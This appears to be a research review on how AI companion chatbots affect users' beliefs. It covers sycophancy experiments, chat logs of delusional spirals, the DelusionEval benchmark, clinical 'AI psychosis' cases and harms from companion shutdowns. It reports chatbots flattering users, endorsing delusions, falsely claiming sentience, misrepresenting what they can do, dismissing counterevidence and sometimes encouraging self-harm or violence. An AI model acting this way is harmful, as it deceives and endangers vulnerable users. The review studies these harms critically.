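In an example with invented numbers, the man who suspects his colleagues of a campaign against him starts by giving it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. He thinks colleagues would be cold in 80% of encounters if there were a campaign and in 40% if there were not. Each cold encounter therefore doubles the odds, and each friendly one cuts them to a third. If there is no campaign, ten typical encounters would include four cold ones and six friendly ones, and his estimate would fall below 1%. But if his AI companion brings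 up ten encounters that match his suspicion, eight cold and two friendly, his estimate rises to 88%. All ten may really have happened, and his only mistake is to treat them as a fair sample.

Experiments on political opinions fit this account. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss four political topics with various chatbots. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased, so they had little reason to correct for the one-sided selection of facts.

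### When ordinary chatbots bring people closer together

The best evidence against this worry comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) that included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. In it, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. After saying which way they were leaning, some decided at once, while others first talked for about three minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

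The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Even so, it did not appear to push people further in the direction they already favored. Those with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted they would end up further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were favorable, and people ended up neither closer together nor further apart than those who had no chat.

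This is probably because even a flattering chatbot passes on facts and objections the user had not considered. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, and flattering language mattered least. Users may also expect some flattery and discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments did not change attitudes, and that only chatbots instructed to be agreeable or disagreeable sometimes did.

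It is doubtful whether the result extends to companions. The convergence was no weaker in moral or subjective decisions, so the subject matter alone may not be decisive. But a chatbot has information about investing that most participants lack, while all its information about the woman's brother comes from her. It could still suggest that he forgot, but it has few facts to correct her with.

Companion users also get about the same level of agreement from most general models. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including several released in 2026, and every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations. Sycophancy had not increased since 2024. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic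 one 4.5, but their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. Users seem to dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but they don't seem to want much more.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments last one sitting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The team randomly assigned them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. It asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

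In Cheng and colleagues' trials, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. This suggests that much of the effect came from criticism lowering confidence. A shorter study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, used different measures. Its participants did say that the agreeable chatbot gave them more confidence and clarity than the neutral one, by 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

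Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but over the three weeks the agreeable chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not explain the difference.

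Participants with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

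Agreeable chatbots may therefore indirectly reduce how much disagreement users hear from other people. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. After talking to the agreeable version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). If the woman feels she has talked enough about her brother, she may never mention the subject to the friend who would have defended him.

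### Warmth, trust and persuasion

Experiments that vary a chatbot's tone separately from its content give little support to the idea that warmth persuades people by making them trust the chatbot. In one study by Cheng and colleagues, with 804 people, a friendly, humanlike reply affected people's judgments no more than a neutral, machinelike one.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults whether to approve an expert-recommended risk budget for a fictional flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It gave every participant the same arguments, but some also got praise and emojis, some got explanations tied to their job or hobbies, and some got both.

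The plain version was the most persuasive. When the chatbot had only warmth or only personal references, participants' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. With both, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither feature detectably affected decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

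Each additional point of trust in the chatbot's competence, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, while each additional point of emotional trust was associated with a 2.9-point smaller fall. If this holds for companions, a user could be very fond of one without believing what it says about floods. But participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions. A few minutes with a chatbot that uses emojis is also a poor test of how a year of kind treatment from a companion would affect a user.

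Lowering people's trust in a chatbot does not seem to protect them much from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. The title is a little too definite, because the results do not rule out a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in people's sense of being right. The team had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest.

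People can also change their minds without liking a chatbot more. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and other scenarios with a control chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, but only the first changed their judgments, and the change was larger two weeks later. The experiment tested deliberate persuasion in a small sample, so it doesn't show that the effects of everyday agreement last as long.

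Warmth may do more harm by making the model less accurate than by affecting the user directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30). The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to almost 12 when the user expressed sadness. Training models to write coldly did not have this effect. A sad user who confides a mistaken belief is therefore particularly likely to be told it is true, and many people turn to companion chatbots when they are sad.

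### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger form of warmth over a longer period. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At one extreme it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal.

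The table shows the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, on 100-point scales:

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
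| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The two results on consciousness concern AI in general, not just the chatbot in the study. Participants could think that AI seems conscious without believing that it is, and most still did not believe it. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the style of that conversation had made no detectable difference to their belief that AI is conscious (+0.9 points), so changing that belief seems to take repeated contact.

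All participants used the same underlying model, so those with the friendly versions had hardly any better evidence of consciousness than the others. The main difference was that their chatbot talked as if it were conscious. But the comparison doesn't show which group's beliefs changed, so some of the 4.9-point difference may have come from cold versions making people more skeptical.

Kirk and colleagues also found signs of dependence. Participants liked the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed, but grew sadder about parting from them. The team estimated that one additional person in 23 came to want the AI more while liking it less. A month of such conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Most effects peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and typical models released in 2025 were approaching that level. In a comparison of 100 models,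 relationship-seeking had increased every year since 2023, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend for sycophancy.

### Shared history

Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model with access to earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access, but memory had little effect on most other measures. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5).

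A companion can seem to know the user without any memory of past conversations. Among people whose model had no access to earlier chats, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalized than the others. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot started afresh each time. Neither experiment tested whether people gave more weight to a companion's interpretation of events because they had been talking to it for longer, which is the least tested way companions might affect belief.

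There is good reason to discount such readings, however. As the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a companion knows only what the user chooses to share. It can't watch how the user behaves or ask anyone else. If the woman complains about her brother forty times, her complaints may contain new details, but they don't confirm one another as reports from forty people might.

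Memory could also make the model's own judgment worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models with memory, suggests that the problem is most pronounced when questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident. Whether a brother meant to hurt his sister, for example, is an ambiguous question.

### Self-understanding

Users also form beliefs about themselves. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) describes a relational view of identity, in which people develop an identity through their interactions with others rather than having a fixed, self-contained one. For example, someone whose friends laugh at their jokes comes to think of themselves as funny. Leuenberger applies this view to AI companions in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2026).

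She sees benefits in talking to a companion. It can prompt reflection, much as a diary does. Users can also try out an identity without risking ridicule, as one teenager did by trying different pronouns in a chat. An agreeable companion can make an insecure person more confident.

The same agreeableness can leave users with a false picture of themselves. If someone is cruel to a companion and it stays friendly, they may not notice that they were cruel. If they believe they are a patient parent, the companion can't see them with their children and disagree. Leuenberger also worries that people may get used to relationships that require no empathy from them, and that shame about having a companion may become part of how they see themselves.

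Rathje and colleagues found that brief chats with an agreeable chatbot made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the three-week study, people with the agreeable chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than people with the neutral one did (d = 0.06). They may have compared themselves slightly more favorably with people they knew (d = 0.11), but that difference could be due to chance. The effect may fade over time, or it may appear mainly when an agreeable chatbot is compared with one that disagrees.

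None of these ratings would detect the confusion about identity that some Reddit users reported when their companions resembled them. The experiments more commonly find that warmth or agreement makes people too sure of their own judgment, and they don't show that it makes people doubt themselves. However, someone can be very sure of an opinion and still need a companion to confirm it every time.

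### Human friends flatter too

Blease (2026), in *AI Psychosis or Friendship?*, argues that critics hold AI companions to a double standard. Friends routinely take our side, soften criticism and think better of us than the evidence warrants, and psychologists regard much of this as healthy. If a best friend may say that an ex-boyfriend was never good enough, it seems unfair to say that the same remark from a chatbot endangers the user's grip on reality. Blease is defending ordinary indulgence, not the severe delusions that some users develop.

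An experiment by Cheng and colleagues directly supports her view. They gave 801 people the same written replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, yet approval had the same effect on their judgments in both cases. Flattery thus seems to do about as much harm whether a person or an AI writes it, so critics who object to it only when it comes from an AI need to explain why.

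The evidence that companions flatter more often than human friends do is weaker than it looks. The humans in Cheng and colleagues' comparison were strangers on the internet, who lose nothing by telling someone they behaved badly. Close friends would probably have been kinder. A fair test would ask people's friends to respond to the same dilemmas, and they might be nearly as sycophantic as GPT-4o.

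Another common objection is that an AI can't return affection. Oxford AI Ethics, in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, cites philosophers who think such a system can offer only an "as-if" friendship. This may make the relationship less valuable, but it has little bearing on whether the user forms false beliefs. A chatbot without feelings could still give honest criticism that a loving mother may be unable to give.

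It matters more that human friends have other sources of information. A friend may have been at the birthday party, may know the brother, and will sometimes hear his version. Most people also have several friends, who don't all flatter them about the same things. Friends can also end the relationship, which Weijers (2025), in *Captive friends*, observes that most companions can't do. When a friend stops calling, someone can learn from it that they have behaved badly, and few companion users will ever get that signal.

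Friends differ in how much they flatter, while one company can make millions of companion chatbots more agreeable with a single update. Even a small effect on each user could then add up to a large one, which gives companies a responsibility that no individual friend has.

Despite these differences, a companion's kind words aren't always harmful. Someone with candid friends can probably enjoy a flattering chatbot safely. The risk is greater for someone who has nobody else to ask, or who stops asking other people because the companion makes them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find larger effects among people with weaker social ties, but their sample came from the general population and probably included few truly isolated people.

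Blease proposes "epistemic braking", which means designing companions to stay supportive while encouraging users to question what they believe. Such a companion might ask the woman whether her brother has forgotten birthdays before. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is, but many would make it more agreeable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. The reasons that most distinguished this choice were that people felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

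## False beliefs that grow over long conversations

The experiments on agreement dealt with ordinary opinions and lasted a few weeks at most. Over months of conversation, some users have come to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel, that someone was watching them, or that their chatbot was a conscious being in torment. Inducing such beliefs in an experiment would be unethical, so the evidence comes from chat logs, tests of models and clinical records.

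### The feedback loop

The best-known explanation comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Here a chatbot takes the place of one of them, and it can reinforce the user's delusion without having any beliefs of its own.

For example, a man who suspects his colleagues of a campaign against him might tell his companion chatbot, which agrees and suggests that they may be coordinating. He returns the next day more certain, and his stronger wording becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply. He also confides in the chatbot more and sees other people less. When a friend offers an innocent explanation, that the colleagues probably just went to lunch, he trusts the chatbot over the friend.

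The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user offers an unusual belief | Visible in chat logs, though sometimes the chatbot supplies the idea |
| The chatbot affirms and extends it | Direct, from chat logs and from tests of many models |
| The user returns with a stronger version | A statistical pattern in 19 people's logs, which cannot establish cause |
| The bond makes outside correction less welcome | Individual cases only |

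Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot in one of six styles, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, so the simulation shows only how one model's text affects another's. A person might have been harder or easier to convince.

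Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to influence. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, but whether they thought it was conscious mattered less.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of real cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their conversations. They recruited through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated.

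The team collected 19 usable logs, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person's log accounts for almost a third of the messages. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 contain delusional content, and the sample is not representative of chatbot users, or even of users who report harm.

Starting from 53 candidate codes, the team settled on 28 in five groups: sycophancy, the relationship, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. To check the scores, human raters labeled 20 messages per code, half of them chosen at random and half because the model had flagged them. The table shows the most frequent codes, plus romantic interest, as averages across the 19 people:

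| What the message does | Share of messages | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | | |
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
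| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| **User** | | |
| Expresses friendship for the chatbot | 21.6% | 5 of 12 |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| Brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 19.3% | 8 of 13 |
| Treats the chatbot as a person or as having rights | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
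| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

Many of these rates are probably too high. In the 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the model flagged the behavior 49 times, while a majority of raters found it 25 times. The figure for grand significance is particularly doubtful, but those for the chatbots' romantic messages and claims of sentience are fairly reliable. There is also no comparison group. Chatbots affirm most users much of the time, so the 65% may be typical.

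The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. This may be partly because a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question. But in the logs, the false idea did not always start with the user. One person came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly.

### Romance and claims of sentience

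All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot repeatedly claimed or implied that it was. Moore and colleagues report both that all 19 users expressed romantic interest and that 15 did. The lower figure matches the number of users who did so at least five times, and it is safer to use because a single flagged message could easily be a mistake. About a fifth of all chatbot messages expressed romantic interest, but the average per user was only 9%, because these messages were concentrated in the largest logs.

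Romance and claims of chatbot sentience tended to occur together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. The usual level is based on all users' conversations, including those of people who rarely flirted, so these ratios partly compare different users. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who tend to have long conversations may be more likely to express romantic interest.

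In some of the stories, attachment and belief develop together. One user who was writing a screenplay with the chatbot grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play that character. The user fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters. Another user repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

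The logs contain less about outside correction, most of which users presumably received or avoided away from the chat. One user showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This illustrates the last step of the loop, but it is a single case. The code for dismissing counterevidence applied to only 2.7% of chatbot messages, and raters agreed on it no more often than chance would predict.

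The researchers checked by hand every message flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, leaving 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. The rate at which they encouraged violence is 17% in the paper's text but 33% in a chart, which lists 17% as the rate of discouraging it. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones, so these percentages describe a few people's conversations. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

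### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that endorses a delusion may only be echoing a user who would have become more convinced anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to look for influence in both directions. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, and the effect fades with every turn. For a user's message:

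log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages + influence of the user's own earlier messages

Each earlier delusional message adds about β × e^(−λn), where β is its initial strength, n is the number of turns since then, and λ is how fast the effect fades. The effect halves every ln 2 / λ turns. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, which gives four kinds of influence:

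| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column accounts for how often such messages occurred. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbots' own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining their delusional replies. If a companion has once agreed that there is a campaign, it tends to keep writing as though there is one, even when the man changes the subject for a while. Starting a new conversation should help, unless the chatbot has a memory feature or the user pastes the old material back in, as one participant did.

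The statistical model fitted the data much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the third step of the loop but does not show that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. When a conversation turns to the user's new theory of physics, the user and the chatbot will both write about it for a while, so their messages will be related even if neither persuades the other. The labeling may make them look more closely related than they are, because the software that labeled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore make the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues describe their result as dependence over time, and note that the labels capture the content of a message, not how firmly the user believes it.

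### DelusionEval

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, so they may not show how newer models behave. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on material from 18 of the users. It used stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. This produced 589 different histories, some used for more than one behavior, for a total of 677 test cases. In each case, the tested model received the real conversation up to a user's message and wrote its own reply, which GPT-5.1 scored for the chosen behavior. Every test used the original transcript, so the new reply never affected what the user said next.

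These are the results for some of the behaviors:

| Share of replies that | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Claim or imply sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Express romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
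| Facilitate violence | 14.6% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Discourage self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

Every model appears much better at not endorsing delusions than the original replies were, including GPT-4o, which wrote most of them. The researchers had selected some of the worst stretches, and a model will usually do better on a second try at its worst moments. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories that the test lacked. GPT-4o's results in the second column are therefore a fairer baseline. By that standard, GPT-5.4 is a large improvement and Claude Opus 4.7 a smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with GPT-4o on these measures, and Grok 4.20 is worse on most of them.

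Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed them in only 9% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6%.

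GPT-5.4, the only model the researchers tested on long conversations, became less safe as conversations grew longer. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages also raised the model's rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often its earlier replies showed the same behavior. Tests that use only short conversations can therefore make a model look safer than it is in long ones.

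The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released others. The GPT-5.4 result shows that a chatbot can usually decline to join in a delusion, even when another model has repeatedly endorsed it earlier in the transcript. The test cannot show whether the users would have listened. A model that disagreed from the start might have prevented some of these conversations, or the users might have switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

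Other evidence suggests that the problem did not end with GPT-4o. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a 2026 JAMA Network study, found that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often responded inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to messages expressing psychotic ideas. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use.

### What "AI psychosis" means

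News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis usually involves false beliefs along with other symptoms, such as hallucinations or disorganized thinking, and many of the reported cases include no psychiatric assessment. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", but even that is a strong term for what a chat log can show. Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion if the person holds on to it despite evidence against it, while Moore and colleagues' coders judged only whether a message seemed to sincerely express an implausible belief. The label also fits poorly for people who use chatbots compulsively without believing anything false, as some users in the Epistemic Rabbit Hole group of the Reddit addiction study may have done.

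The label is also vague about cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it for psychosis either induced by or associated with AI. A chatbot might trigger an episode in someone who was well, worsen an existing one, or only be the subject of the delusion, as radio and television have been for earlier patients.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried to separate these possibilities in their patients' records. They found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%, which leaves at most four patients in whom it may have set off new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of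 having used it. The clinicians' rating system has not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one center.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode. This could mean that chatbots help bring on psychosis in people who had never had it. But one of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, points out that people in the early stages are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers", so they would turn to a chatbot after the illness had begun.

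Earlier mental illness is common among people who report harm, but not universal. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 55% of those who wrote about themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. Across all 185 reports, including those from relatives, companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Chatbots may also have validated beliefs in the other 52, since many accounts were short and the form did not ask about it systematically. The reports came through the Human Line Project, which also supplied some of the chat logs, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

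In most reports that gave a date, the harm began in mid-2025. That April, OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT had gained memory across conversations. The timing fits the feedback loop. However, the form opened in August 2025, when people would have been most likely to report recent harm, and chatbot use was growing anyway.

Individual cases show why cause and symptom are hard to separate. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode to a drug, so the chatbot probably made it worse but did not start it. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department after a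 week with cold symptoms, no sleep, confusion and bizarre behavior. She had a mild fever and believed she had special powers. Her phone held thousands of messages to a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and had implied that she had supernatural powers. It may have given her the idea that she had powers. An infection or a week without sleep could also have caused the confusion, and the messages may have shaped what she believed while confused.

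Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom of illness or a cause of it. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little, talk a great deal and have grand ideas, which would produce a long chat log full of delusions. But months of late-night conversation could also deprive a vulnerable person of the sleep that was keeping them well. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

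The order of events would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If sleep and behavior usually change before the conversations become strange, the chatbot is more likely to be amplifying an existing illness. If the conversations change first, in people with no earlier symptoms, the case that chatbots can start an illness will be much stronger.

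## Harms reported from changes, shutdowns and safety limits

Making a companion chatbot less flirtatious or less agreeable can protect some users but distress others. Many people say the harm began when a company changed, restricted or shut down a companion they were happy with. Their complaint is about losing closeness, and it needs a different remedy from complaints about too much closeness.

### Thirty disruptions

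Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered or ended relationships that users already had with a chatbot. They sorted the cases by what changed and why:

| What changed | Cases | For safety or regulatory reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion, character or model disappeared | 11 | 5 | Soulmate closed |
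| Users could talk less or keep less history | 7 | 2 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chat |
| The company narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | 5 | Character.AI restricted romance for teenagers |
| A new model ran the same companion | 4 | 1 | Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2 |
| One way of reaching the companion closed | 2 | 1 | SpicyChat left Apple's app store |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | 1 | Replika dropped erotic roleplay |

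Half of the disruptions had a safety or regulatory reason. That category includes app store rules and copyright claims against Character.AI's characters, so fewer than half were attempts to protect users.

The Soulmate shutdown is the simplest case because users could no longer talk to their companions at all. The company announced it about a week ahead but gave users no help with the transition. Do and colleagues cite a study by Jaime Banks of 58 users, many of whom described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Most tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users held digital funerals.

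### Replika without erotic roleplay

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had responded to users' sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

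In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to label the emotion in each of 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts per day rose from 23 before the removal to 141 after it, while positive posts per day rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update that June.

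Posts with terms such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many users were evidently angry customers, whether or not they were also grieving. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labeled sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 60 of these the user linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing it altogether.

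To separate grief from annoyance, the team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing Replika (75 out of 100 for each), but they expected to mourn Replika more. Their average mourning rating was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet.

Boles describes a later study, led by De Freitas, of 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived. The earlier study gives the same Replika figure after the update but a higher one before it, so the rise was either 13 or 25 percentage points. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.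 These figures come from counting words in posts, and nobody assessed the people who wrote them.

Forum posts cannot show that an update caused grief in any particular user, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran two experiments. They asked 320 users of companion apps, and then another 302, to imagine that their own companion had just been updated. Each person read one version and rated how much they would mourn the original:

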